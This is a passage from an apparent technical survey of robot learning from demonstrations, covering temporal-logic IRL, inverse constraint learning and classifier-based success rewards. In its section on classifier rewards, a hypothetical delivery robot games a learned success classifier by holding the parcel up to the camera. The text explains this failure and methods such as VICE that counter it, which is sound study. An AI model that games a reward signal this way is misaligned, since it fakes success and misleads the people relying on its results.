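
Demonstrations could largely replace the clause about red cells because the rule is the same at every stage of the task. A reward on cells and actions can therefore express it, and one of the features already measured the chance of entering a red cell. A reward for repeating demonstrated moves also draws the robot onto routes without red cells. But when the robot is off those routes and near an obstacle, a single wrong move ends in failure.

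Missing memory is a different problem. If the owner of the delivery robot omits the clause about the desk, the automaton no longer records whether the robot has visited it. The hall is then the same state before and after the scan, so no reward on that state can make "left" the better move before the scan and "right" better after it. More demonstrations would only confirm that the demonstrator goes each way half the time.

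### Carrying the reward to another map

In all three cases, the largest weight is on repeating demonstrated moves. This feature refers to particular cells of the training grid, so it would have no meaning on another map.

In a later chapter, Wen replaced the hand-made features with a neural network. Its inputs were the colours of the nine cells around the robot, the stage of the automaton and the action. The task was to visit three objects in a fixed order without touching an obstacle. After training with 100 demonstrations on one grid, the method computed new policies for grids with the objects and obstacles in random positions, with an average success probability close to 1. Behavioural cloning with the same automaton did well on the training grid but poorly on the new ones, while IRL without the automaton did badly even in training. The demonstrations came from a simulated expert whose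 reward was defined on the same pairs of cell and stage, so the learner had a correct model of the expert's memory, which it might not have for a human demonstrator.

Wen repeated the deletion test here as well. Without the rule about obstacles, performance on new grids declined, especially when there were few demonstrations.

Results on a larger map were less encouraging. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)* (Lennon, 2021) describes how US Army researchers applied the 2017 method to a simulation of Camp Lejeune, which might need a grid of 250 by 250 cells. They could train a robot to prefer certain terrain and avoid forbidden areas, but it didn't reliably reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the robot was uncertain about the terrain or because the learning didn't transfer between places.

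### When the robot sees less than the demonstrator

Demonstrations can also mislead a robot that lacks information the demonstrator had. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, study this in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on the hidden state. Instead of adding the formula to the objective with a weight, they require

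P(the policy satisfies the formula) ≥ λ

for a threshold λ chosen in advance. Subject to this, the policy should match the demonstrations' return and otherwise be as random as possible. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so their algorithm solves a series of linear approximations and checks each new policy against the original problem. It also allows the policy to fall short of λ at a penalty, because the approximate problem might otherwise have no solution. The result is only a local optimum, and it may miss the threshold.

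In one test, the robot had to leave a maze of 14 cells while avoiding two traps. It could sense only the walls around it, which made six of the corridor cells look identical. The formula was G ¬trap (never enter a trap), with a threshold of 0.9. Without the formula, a policy with no memory earned 57% less reward when its demonstrator could see the whole maze than when its demonstrator had partial observation. Giving the policy ten memory states reduced the gap to 18%. With the formula, it made almost no difference whether the demonstrator could see the whole maze.

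This memory helps the robot work out from past observations where it is, whereas the stages of an automaton record what the robot has already done.

In a harder game, the robot had to reach an exit before two patrolling players detected it. The learner failed without the formula, and its weights on reaching the exit and saving moves were apparently close to zero. With the formula and a threshold of 0.98, the learned policy was optimal. These results assume that the learner has an accurate model of how the environment behaves and how often its sensors are wrong.

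### Formulas as losses and rankings

A formula can also act on the learned movement directly, without a reward. Innes and Ramamoorthy, in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, train a neural network to produce a smooth robot movement by minimising

imitation loss + η × logic loss

The imitation loss is the average squared distance from the demonstrated path, and η sets the weight of the logic loss, which measures how far the movement is from satisfying the formula. Suppose the hand must always stay at least 10 cm from a vase, and its distances at four steps are 15, 12, 7 and 14 cm. The shortfalls are 0, 0, 3 and 0, and the loss for "always" is the largest of these, 3. For "eventually", the loss is the smallest shortfall, since meeting the condition at one step is enough. A logic loss of zero means the movement satisfies the formula.

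Neural networks need smooth functions to learn from, so Innes and Ramamoorthy replace the smallest of the shortfalls x₁, x₂, … with

−γ · log(exp(−x₁/γ) + exp(−x₂/γ) + …)

and use a similar approximation for the largest. The guarantee about zero loss holds only as γ approaches zero. With γ = 0.1, a movement of 100 steps that misses its target by 0.4 at every step has an "eventually" loss of about −0.06, although it never arrives.

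Innes and Ramamoorthy also train against counterexamples. For each demonstration, an optimiser searches nearby starting conditions for one that makes the current movement violate the formula, and the network then trains on that case. This encourages the network to satisfy the formula from starting conditions that aren't in the data, although the search can miss some violations. On a PR-2 robot, a user could begin with an imperfect demonstration of reaching or pouring and improve the robot's success by adding specifications, such as not tipping the cup until it was close to the bowl.

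Signal temporal logic extends the same idea to continuous measurements and time limits. It gives each trajectory a robustness score, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. If the rule is to stay at least 10 cm away, a closest approach of 15 cm scores 5 and one of 7 cm scores −3. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2021) uses such formulas to rank demonstrations and construct rewards, so that a careless demonstration counts less than a careful one. The method outperformed maximum causal entropy IRL, a relative of the maximum-entropy method, in grid worlds and simulated control tasks. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) puts several formulas into a graph to handle tasks whose sub-goals depend on one another over time.

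The ranking of demonstrations can depend on arbitrary units, because the robustness of "p and q" is the smaller of the scores for p and q. Suppose demonstration A satisfies p by 5 cm and q by 1 second, while B satisfies p by 2 cm and q by 3 seconds. B ranks higher, with 2 against 1. If we measure time in tenths of a second, A ranks higher, with 5 against 2. Someone has to decide how many centimetres should count as much as a second, because the logic doesn't specify this.

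### Inferring the formula from demonstrations

If nobody has written a formula, a learner can try to infer one from the demonstrations, but this brings back the ambiguity of IRL. A formula that is always true fits every demonstration, just as the all-zero reward does. So does a formula that allows only the recorded trajectories.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues began a line of work that uses the maximum-entropy principle to choose between formulas, favouring those that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random behaviour would. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) is part of this work. Bayesian methods instead consider only formulas that fit common templates, such as "eventually do X", "never do Y" and "do X before Y", and combine a prior over these formulas with the likelihood of the demonstrations.

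The delivery robot's first room shows how such methods can go wrong. Suppose the demonstrator chooses at random among the options that satisfy the formula. The dry route then has probability 1/2 under "eventually deliver", because the muddy route also satisfies that formula, and probability 1 under "eventually deliver and never touch mud". Each dry demonstration doubles the odds in favour of the stricter formula, and after ten of them the odds are 1,024 to 1. But the owner accepts muddy deliveries when there is no dry route. In the muddy room no policy can satisfy the stricter formula, so all policies score zero and the robot has no reason to deliver.

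The blue strip causes the same problem for formulas. Demonstrations that avoid the mud and stay on the blue strip satisfy both "never touch mud" and "never leave the blue strip", so the choice between these formulas depends on the prior.

Failed attempts would provide more information, and most methods for learning formulas need them. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* argues that asking a person to drop a fragile object or crash a robot can be unsafe. It instead assumes that demonstrators approximately minimise some cost, such as path length. An earlier version, *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020), generates lower-cost trajectories and uses them to rule out formulas. If a demonstrator takes a long way round, the shortcut presumably violates the formula. This gives the learner a negative example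 without an accident, but it doesn't show which feature of the shortcut was unacceptable. If the demonstrator took the detour out of habit, the inference could also rule out the correct formula.

Other methods infer the automaton itself. A reward machine is an automaton that gives a reward when it moves from one stage to another, so learning one from demonstrations requires finding both the stages and the rewards. If all the examples are successful, an automaton with a single accepting stage fits them, and the learner needs another criterion for adding a second stage. Lennon describes a system that learned an automaton together with a neural-network reward on a 14-by-14 grid. It outperformed other IRL methods but needed 2,000 to 10,000 iterations, which the Army researchers considered too many for their larger simulation.

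Newer work learns task specifications in other forms. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) infers automata with probabilities attached, and *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (Baert, 2025) aims for task descriptions that people can understand. The owner can notice a rule like "never leave the blue strip" in a readable description and delete it, which is harder to do with a list of reward weights.

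### Errors that remain with a written formula

A formula can permit behaviour that its author meant to exclude. Wen and colleagues wrote the order of the goals as

(¬yellow U (F green1 ∧ F green2)) ∧ F yellow

This doesn't require the robot to visit both green cells before yellow, although it looks as if it does. "F green1 ∧ F green2" is already true at the first step if the robot will visit both green cells at any later time, so the "until" imposes no order. This does no harm in the paper's grid, because the robot can't leave the yellow cell. On a map where it could leave, the robot could satisfy the whole formula by touching yellow first and then driving through red cells to the green ones, because the rule against red applies only until the first visit to yellow. The formula (¬yellow U green1) ∧ (¬yellow U green2) ∧ F yellow would enforce the order.

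Experts can also misread their own formulas. In an experiment with a simulated ground vehicle, Djeumou and colleagues used ¬gravel U goal (avoid gravel until reaching the goal) and wrote that it doesn't necessarily force the vehicle to reach the goal. Their own definition of "until" does require this, so a parked vehicle violates the formula even though their explanation would allow it.

Even a correct formula depends on detectors for its events. Suppose a sensor falsely reports the desk at 1% of steps, independently each time. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one false report is about 40%. A single false report moves the automaton to "scanned" permanently, and the robot then delivers an unscanned parcel while the automaton records a success. In the Camp Lejeune simulation, the labels for terrain could change as the robot moved. If the error rates are known, a planner can take them into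 account, as Djeumou and colleagues do for a sensor that classifies terrain correctly 90% of the time. (Learned success detectors have similar problems.)

The automaton can also become too large. Visiting n places in a fixed order takes n + 2 stages, but visiting them in any order before a final goal takes 2ⁿ + 2, because the automaton has to record every combination of places already visited. With ten places there are 1,026 stages, and on a grid of 250 by 250 cells the product has about 64 million pairs of cell and stage. In the worst case, the number of stages grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Tasks without an end, such as patrolling, need automata for infinite sequences. The traditional procedure builds a nondeterministic automaton, converts it to a deterministic one, and then forms the product. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025)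 is about reducing the number of states in such automata.

A formula also leaves out how well the robot does the task. In the corridor, a robot that has scanned its parcel and turns towards the door only 1% of the time still delivers with probability 1, after an average of 100 visits to the hall. A robot that goes straight there has the same satisfaction probability. In Wen's grid, the demonstrations and the time feature supplied the missing preference for finishing sooner. Signal temporal logic could add a deadline, but two robots that both meet it would still count as equally successful unless the learner compares their margins.

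The probability of success also doesn't depend on how bad the failures are. Suppose that on one route the robot delivers 90% of the time and otherwise falls down a staircase, while on another it delivers 85% of the time and otherwise ends up parked. Under the formula ¬stairs U door, the first route scores higher. The owner could rule it out by adding a separate constraint on the policy that limits the probability of a fall.

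## What do constraints add, given or inferred?

A constraint lets the owner forbid the staircase without deciding how many deliveries would make up for a fall. The owner can write the constraint down before training, or the learner can infer it from what a careful demonstrator avoids. In both cases, the demonstrations reflect both the reward and the constraint, and a learner can mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

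### Maximising reward under a limit

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) define a constrained decision problem as

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

where c is a cost that is never negative and ε is the threshold. If ε is zero, the constraint is hard, and every trajectory has to avoid the costly states. If ε is larger, the constraint is soft, and some trajectories may cost more than ε as long as the average doesn't.

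Suppose a robot has seen one muddy trip, treated it as optimal, and inferred a = 1 and b = 0.2. Without a constraint, it would always drive through the mud in the first room, for a return of 1.2 instead of 1. If the owner allows 0.3 mud cells per trip on average, the robot will take the muddy route on 30% of trips and the dry route on the rest. With a limit of zero, it will always take the dry route, although the inferred reward is still wrong.

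The constraint can only remove policies. In the room where every route crosses mud, a robot with b = −3 stays put under any limit, because staying put already gives it the highest reward.

We can often replace a limit with a penalty. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that, for an agent that also gets a bonus for randomness, a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with some multiple of the cost subtracted from the reward. The right multiple depends on the environment. For the robot with b = 0.2 and a limit of 0.3, the penalty for a mud cell is 0.2 in the first room, where a dry route is available, and 1.2 in the muddy room. Without the bonus, the robot is indifferent at these penalties, so the limit is still needed to determine how often it crosses. If the robot kept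 the penalty of 0.2 in the muddy room, it would deliver on every trip and exceed the limit more than threefold.

### Checking each policy against a known constraint

A policy learned from safe demonstrations can still be unsafe. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives an example on an 8-by-8 grid where each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The demonstrator's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but none of the 10,000 recorded trips entered one. From these recordings, ordinary apprenticeship learning inferred a reward that was high at the goal but about the same in the unsafe cells as in their neighbours. The resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell.

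Zhou and Li, who later developed PAGAR, added a limit p* on this probability and a program that checks whether a policy stays within it. Their method starts with any policy known to be safe, such as staying in the first cell, then repeats four steps.

1. Compute the best policy for the current reward weights.
2. Use a model checker to calculate the policy's exact probability of reaching an unsafe state.
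3. If the probability is within the limit, add the policy to a list of safe candidates. If not, extract a counterexample, which is a smallest set of failing trajectories whose total probability exceeds p*.
4. Choose new weights that make the demonstrations score well above the safe candidates, and the safe candidates score well above the counterexamples.

The fourth step weights imitation by k, a number between 0 and 1, and the counterexamples by 1 − k. At the start, k is 1. Each unsafe policy moves k halfway towards a lower bound. Each safe policy raises that bound to the current k and resets k to 1, so the search continues for a safe policy that imitates more closely. The search stops when a safe policy matches the demonstrations' feature counts closely enough or when k has almost reached the bound. In the second case, it returns the safe candidate closest to the demonstrations.

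The counterexamples supply failures that are missing from the demonstrations. On the grid, the final policy's unsafe probability was 19.0% with p* = 20% and 4.2% with p* = 5%, the latter well below the demonstrator's.

The method also guarantees that its output satisfies the limit and is at least as close to the demonstrations as the initial safe policy. This ensures little about task performance, since the initial policy may do nothing. Zhou and Li tested this trade-off on two standard control problems with 2,000 safe demonstrations each. In one, a cart must keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, and in the other, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill within 66 steps.

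| Limit p* | Pole: chance of violation | Pole: steps upright | Car: chance of violation | Car: steps to the top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | never arrives |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | not tested | not tested |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | not tested | not tested |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | never arrives |

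The safest cart policy lets the pole fall at once, so the cart never has to move into the restricted zone, and the safest car policy stays at the bottom of the valley. Both obey the constraint perfectly but fail the task. At p* = 20%, the learned car policy also satisfies its limit but never finishes the task.

The percentages in the table come from a model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, because the exact dynamics of these two problems were unknown to the learner. The guarantee therefore applies to the model, and the real violation rate could differ.

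### How a constraint hides the reward

A driver who travels at exactly the speed limit doesn't reveal how much faster they would like to go. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this. They assume that the learner knows the constraints and sees exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

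In the smallest example, the demonstrator chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2 points. It would normally choose the better one 88% of the time, but a constraint caps this at 75%, so the demonstrations show the better action three times as often as the other. If the learner doesn't account for the cap, it takes the logarithm of 3 and infers a gap of 1.1 points instead of 2. With the cap included, it can infer only that the gap is at least 1.1.

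This is consistent with the rule that new information never enlarges the feasible set, because learning about the cap replaces the uninformed learner's wrong model of the demonstrator with a correct one. The feasible set under the wrong model was smaller but excluded the true reward, which the larger set contains.

The same thing happens whenever a constraint binds, meaning the demonstrator is at the limit. The learner can then add any positive multiple of the constraint's cost to the reward without changing the demonstrator's best policy. This ambiguity is in addition to the ambiguity from potential-based shaping. A constraint that doesn't bind adds none.

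Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a learned reward is sure to give the right policy for every small change in the dynamics and every choice of thresholds only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Demonstrations from one environment can't recover the reward that closely if it may be any function of state and action, but they can if we restrict the possible rewards so that no two differ only by shaping and constraint costs. A computer can check this condition when the dynamics are known.

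A test on a grid of 36 cells compared learners that used the two constraints with learners that did not. Some learners could place reward in any cell, and others only in the 20 boundary cells, a restriction that passes the check. The table gives the shortfall in the demonstrator's objective with the original constraints and after lifting them.

| Learner | Constraints in place | Constraints lifted |
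| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the constraints, boundary rewards only | about 0 | about 0 |
| Knows the constraints, reward in any cell | about 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the constraints, boundary rewards only | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints, reward in any cell | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The learner in the last row did well at first because it could imitate the constraints by lowering the reward of the restricted cells. Once the constraints were gone, those penalties remained and it did worst of the four. A robot that must work under changing rules therefore benefits from knowing which parts of the demonstrated behaviour were due to a rule. The near-perfect result in the first row depends on a restriction that happened to be correct, and all four learners had unlimited data.

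### Inferring constraints from what the demonstrator avoids

If nobody has written the constraint down, the learner can infer it from demonstrations. Inverse constraint learning assumes that the learner knows the reward and that the demonstrator maximises it without breaking any constraints. As with the shortcuts that ruled out formulas, any behaviour that would earn more reward than the demonstration must then break a constraint.

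Liu and colleagues describe the procedure on a grid where the task is to reach a goal by the shortest path. With no constraints yet, the learner plans a straight line. The demonstrator took a detour, so the learner marks cells on the straight line as forbidden and plans again. The new path is still shorter than the demonstrated one, so the learner marks more cells. It repeats this until the planned path matches the demonstration.

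In general, this is an optimisation with two levels. Write J(π, f) for the expected total of f under policy π. For each task k, with a known reward rₖ, the inner level finds

πₖ = the policy that maximises J(π, rₖ) subject to J(π, ĉ) ≤ δ

where ĉ is the current guess at the constraint and δ is a small allowance. The outer level then updates the guess to

ĉ = the cost c that maximises the average over tasks of J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)

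where πₖᴱ is the demonstrator's policy for task k. The outer level amounts to training a classifier to tell the states the learner visits from those the demonstrator visits. In practice, it compares the demonstrator with the learner's policies from all rounds so far. Demonstrations from many tasks help to identify which cell on an avoided shortcut is forbidden.

The reward has to be known because, as Liu and colleagues explain, many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. If the assumed reward is incomplete, the learner will treat whatever is missing as a prohibition. Suppose the delivery robot loses 0.1 points for each cell it travels. A short route has four cells, one of them muddy, and a long route has six dry cells. The owner dislikes mud but doesn't forbid it, and each muddy cell subtracts another 0.5 points, so the short route is worth 0.1 and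 the long route 0.4. A learner whose reward includes deliveries and distance but not mud calculates 0.6 for the short route and 0.4 for the long one. When the demonstrator takes the long route, the learner infers that mud is forbidden. If the only route to a room has four cells, one of them muddy, the robot will then not make the delivery, even though the owner would still gain 0.1 points from it.

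### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with the correct reward, the learner may not recover the constraint the demonstrator had in mind. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, so a careful demonstrator will never let it get closer than that at full speed, although at 0.9 metres it has not yet hit the wall. Because the demonstrations never include this combination of position and speed, the learner marks it as forbidden.

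Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that inverse constraint learning recovers a backward reachable tube in the ideal case. This tube is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable whatever the robot does, including the failure states themselves. Forbidding the whole tube leaves the demonstrator's best policies unchanged, because no safe policy could enter it anyway. Safe demonstrations therefore look the same whether the demonstrator is avoiding only the failure states or the whole tube.

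Their main theorem compares an unconstrained learner, which visits every state with nonzero probability, with a demonstrator that visits every state outside the tube with nonzero probability. A perfect classifier then assigns infinite cost to exactly the states in the tube. In this idealised case the reward hardly matters, because the forbidden states are those the demonstrator never visits. Real demonstrations also leave many safe states unvisited, so the reward has to help separate the states the demonstrator avoided from those it had no reason to visit.

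Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle despite disturbances. An agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a less agile one by up to 0.7. The constraint learned from about 200 demonstrations per car was close to the obstacle for the agile car and noticeably larger for the less agile one. Both constraints resembled the tubes that a separate numerical method computed from the dynamics. According to the paper, the remaining errors came from places with few demonstrations.

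The tube depends on the demonstrator's robot, so the constraint may not suit another robot. A robot that can stop in 0.25 metres would still have to slow down one metre from the wall, and it might have no permitted route through a narrow passage.

A robot that needs 2 metres to stop, however, will slow down in time if it plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes, so the inherited constraint doesn't hurt its performance. Qadri and colleagues argue that moving a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one makes the second over-cautious. This doesn't follow if the second robot's possible actions are a subset of the first's, as in their two cars. Wherever the first robot can't avoid failure, the second can't either, so any safe policy for the second would avoid those states anyway. The constraint is dangerous when a controller checks only whether the current state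 is forbidden, because a robot that needs 2 metres to stop could then drive at full speed to the 1-metre mark and hit the wall.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint rules out. This intersection should be closer to the real failure set, but they haven't tested this.

### Learning the reward and the constraint together

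People who share the same rules often want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer both from a mixed set of demonstrations without knowing who produced which. Their method, MOCI, assumes K types of demonstrator. Each type has its own reward weights and follows the maximum-entropy model, but trajectories through a forbidden cell have a probability of zero for everyone. The method alternates between three updates:

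- estimate how likely it is that each demonstration came from each type;
- adjust each type's weights to fit the demonstrations it probably produced;
- among the cells nobody visited, find the one whose prohibition would raise the likelihood of the data most, and forbid it if the gain exceeds a threshold.

The test used 20 trajectories on a 25-cell grid, 10 from demonstrators who liked grass and 10 from demonstrators who liked rocks, with water forbidden to all. The mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of demonstrator. If each cell counts as either right or wrong, that is less than one wrong cell on average, compared with about six and nine for the earlier methods.

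The separate types don't seem to explain this improvement. Over 50 repetitions, the same method had an error of 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, and the standard deviations were larger than either error. Modelling two types did slightly improve the fit to the demonstrations.

The threshold has to separate cells the owner dislikes from cells that are forbidden, which is hard because forbidding an unvisited cell can't make the demonstrations less likely. In the delivery robot's first room, the dry route has a probability of 0.51 under the owner's true weights, and would have a probability of 0.73 if the mud were forbidden. The log-likelihood gain is 0.37 per trip. The learner wouldn't forbid the mud with a threshold of 0.5, but it would with the threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues use in the comparison of one and two types, even though it already has the right penalty for mud.

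More dry trips would strengthen the evidence for a prohibition here. One gives odds of only 1.4 to 1 in its favour, but ten give 39 to 1, because someone who merely disliked mud would probably have crossed it at least once in ten trips. MOCI averages the gain over trips, so ten dry trips count no more than one. If the demonstrator always takes the best route, further trips again add no evidence.

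Missing data has a similar effect. In the illustrated example, MOCI correctly marked the water cells as forbidden, but it also marked ordinary cells that neither type of demonstrator had reason to visit. These false positives became less common with more demonstrations and slightly more common on larger grids, where the same 20 trajectories covered a smaller share of the cells.

### Learning constraints without unsafe data

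Inverse constraint learning usually needs examples of behaviour that the demonstrator rejected, and the learner may break the unknown constraint by trying such behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method that instead generates this behaviour in a dynamics model fitted to the demonstrations. CF-KKT then trains a neural network to represent the constraint, using two kinds of evidence.

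Constraints can be inferred from the demonstrations themselves. If a small change of course would have earned more reward and the demonstrator didn't make it, a constraint must have prevented it there. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the solutions of constrained optimisation problems, make this precise using the slopes of the reward and the constraint.

The other comes from imagined alternatives. The method takes a stretch of 24 demonstrated steps, perturbs the actions in 64 random ways and simulates each version in the learned model. It scores each version by the reward along the way plus an estimate of the reward still to come. Versions that score higher than the demonstrated actions become examples of forbidden behaviour. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a version must break the constraint at some step if the demonstrator is optimal and the models are exact.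 The proof doesn't show which step, so the training raises the average cost over the whole stretch and can penalise harmless states.

In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT received about 30,000 safe transitions per maze, while the competing methods also received 7,000 that might include violations. The forbidden regions it inferred overlapped the true ones by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, the main competitor, scored 0.425. Robots that planned with the learned constraints spent less time in forbidden areas in every maze, for example 8.5% of steps instead of 20.0% in one.

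On five simulated walking and running tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, though the return fell on three of them. The constraint learner used only safe data, but the policies in this comparison were then trained on a dataset that included unsafe behaviour. The results therefore don't show that the whole process works without unsafe data.

Knowing the form of the constraint reduces the data needed. A related method from the same paper was used to locate a line that a simulated cheetah had to stay on one side of. From a single demonstration, it estimated the line's position as −2.98, close to the true value of −3. It was less accurate for a simulated ant with the same kind of limit, estimating −2.05.

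Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed reward is wrong. They replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, and then with one trained to predict both its values and its slopes. The table gives the average number of violations per 1,000 steps over ten runs.

| Task | True reward | Learned values | Learned values and slopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
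| Ant with a speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant with joint limits | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Cheetah | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

So a reward that is only approximately right can produce a much worse constraint. Learning the slopes helped in every task, but it requires the slopes of the true reward, which a learner wouldn't have without knowing that reward.

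### Safe but useless

A learned constraint can also help train a safety filter for a controller designed only to reach the goal. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains the filter on these labels. The filter changes the controller's actions as little as possible while keeping the system out of the unsafe states.

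The filter had collision rates of 0.2% on a simulated pendulum and 1.8% on a simulated car, nearly as good as a filter trained on the true labels. But a simulated quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, crashed in 17.1% of trials with this filter, compared with 1.5% with the filter trained on the true labels.

In these experiments, the demonstrator used the same underlying controller as the learner. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if a demonstrator departs from that controller for reasons other than safety, the method will treat the states the demonstrator avoided as forbidden. This is the same error as assuming the wrong reward, and it makes the filter too cautious.

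Extreme caution is easy to miss if we only count collisions. In a test where a simple robot had to cross a plane with one obstacle in the middle, it had no collisions with either Yang and Sibai's filter or an older method that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. But the robot reached the goal in 80.6% of trials with Yang and Sibai's filter and only 9.8% with the older method.

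## What do success labels add?

A success label records whether the robot reached its goal, which it may fail to do even if it never collides with anything. People find these labels easy to give because they can recognise a well-draped tablecloth, for example, without being able to define one. But a robot in training passes through far more states than anyone could label, so a learned model has to supply most of the labels, and the robot can then exploit that model's mistakes.

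### A classifier as the reward

In the basic method, the user collects images of the finished task and of unfinished ones, and trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state s counts as a success. The reward is

r(s) = log p(success | s)

which is 0 when the classifier is certain of success and becomes more negative as success looks less likely.

The final states of demonstrations can serve as examples of success, and the actions can train a starting policy. A good starting policy matters because success labels provide little information about a policy that almost never succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a label provides about 0.01 bits on average, compared with 0.66 bits at a success rate of 17%.

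### How a policy finds the classifier's mistakes

The classifier is reliable only on states that resemble its training images, but training pushes the policy toward any state that scores high. Suppose a camera above the door judges the delivery robot's work, and the reward is the log of the classifier's success probability. The classifier gives a parcel on the doorstep a probability of 0.95 and an empty doorstep 0.05. Its training images don't include the robot holding a parcel up to the lens, and it gives that image 0.9. If the robot succeeds in 60% of its delivery attempts, those attempts earn −1.23 on average, whereas holding up the parcel earns −0.11 every time. A false success can thus be the better strategy even if it scores lower than a real one, as long as it is easier to reach. More training only makes the robot better at holding up the parcel, because the classifier is fixed and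 isn't updated to label the new images as failures.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, tested a fixed classifier of this sort, with a random policy supplying the examples of failure. A simulated four-legged robot that had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away finished 2.71 metres from it on average. Their own method, VICE, keeps updating the classifier by repeating three steps:

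1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the classifier to tell the user's examples of success from these recordings.
3. Update the policy to earn more under the new classifier.

Once the robot starts holding up parcels, those images become negative examples and the robot is no longer rewarded for doing so. With VICE, the crawling robot finished 0.64 metres from the goal. A robot that received the true success signal finished 1.61 metres away, probably because that signal stays at zero until the robot reaches the goal, while the classifier's output can rise as the robot approaches.

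The policy's recordings eventually include real successes too. Suppose all the user's examples show a parcel on the doorstep, and so does a fraction q of an equal number of images from the policy. An ordinary classifier then gives that state a probability of 1/(1 + q), which falls from 1 to 0.5 as the robot masters the task. VICE allows for this by giving its classifier the form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

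where π is the current policy, whose probabilities the learner knows. D can fall to 0.5 at a success without pulling down p, from which the reward comes. This doesn't help with kinds of success that the user never showed. If all the examples show daylight, a parcel delivered at night counts only as a negative.

VICE also needed many examples, including 10,000 images for a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reduced this to 80 by having the robot ask a person for labels. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the person the state that the classifier has scored highest since the last question, and the person marks it as a success or a failure. Asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, a common rule in machine learning, worked less well, since only high-scoring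 states can be false successes. The table gives success rates on a real robot arm over ten trials per task.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The robot asked 25, 50 and 75 questions on the three tasks, covering less than half a percent of the states it visited. The rule for choosing questions favors states that the classifier scores highly, so the robot is unlikely to ask about a new kind of success that gets a low score.

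### Failed demonstrations as negatives

A person's failed demonstration often comes close to success, which makes it a more useful negative example than the mostly obvious failures of an untrained policy. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) describes a system that trains its policy only on successful demonstrations but trains its critic, a model that judges the robot's behaviour, on failed ones as well. When the critic was trained only on successes, the robot picked up a Lego brick in 12 of 50 attempts and put one into a bowl in 6 of 50, about the same as the baseline.

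Marking a whole failed demonstration as negative would be a mistake, because a demonstrator who drops the parcel may have carried it correctly for the previous 40 steps. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, therefore give a value of zero only to the final frames of a failed attempt. The learner still has to work out which earlier steps led to the failure.

### From one bit to a signal at every step

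Fu and colleagues offer one way to spread success over time. If the goal is for the robot to succeed at least once, then the probability P(t) of a success at step t or later is

P(t) = p(t) + (1 − p(t)) × average of P(t + 1)

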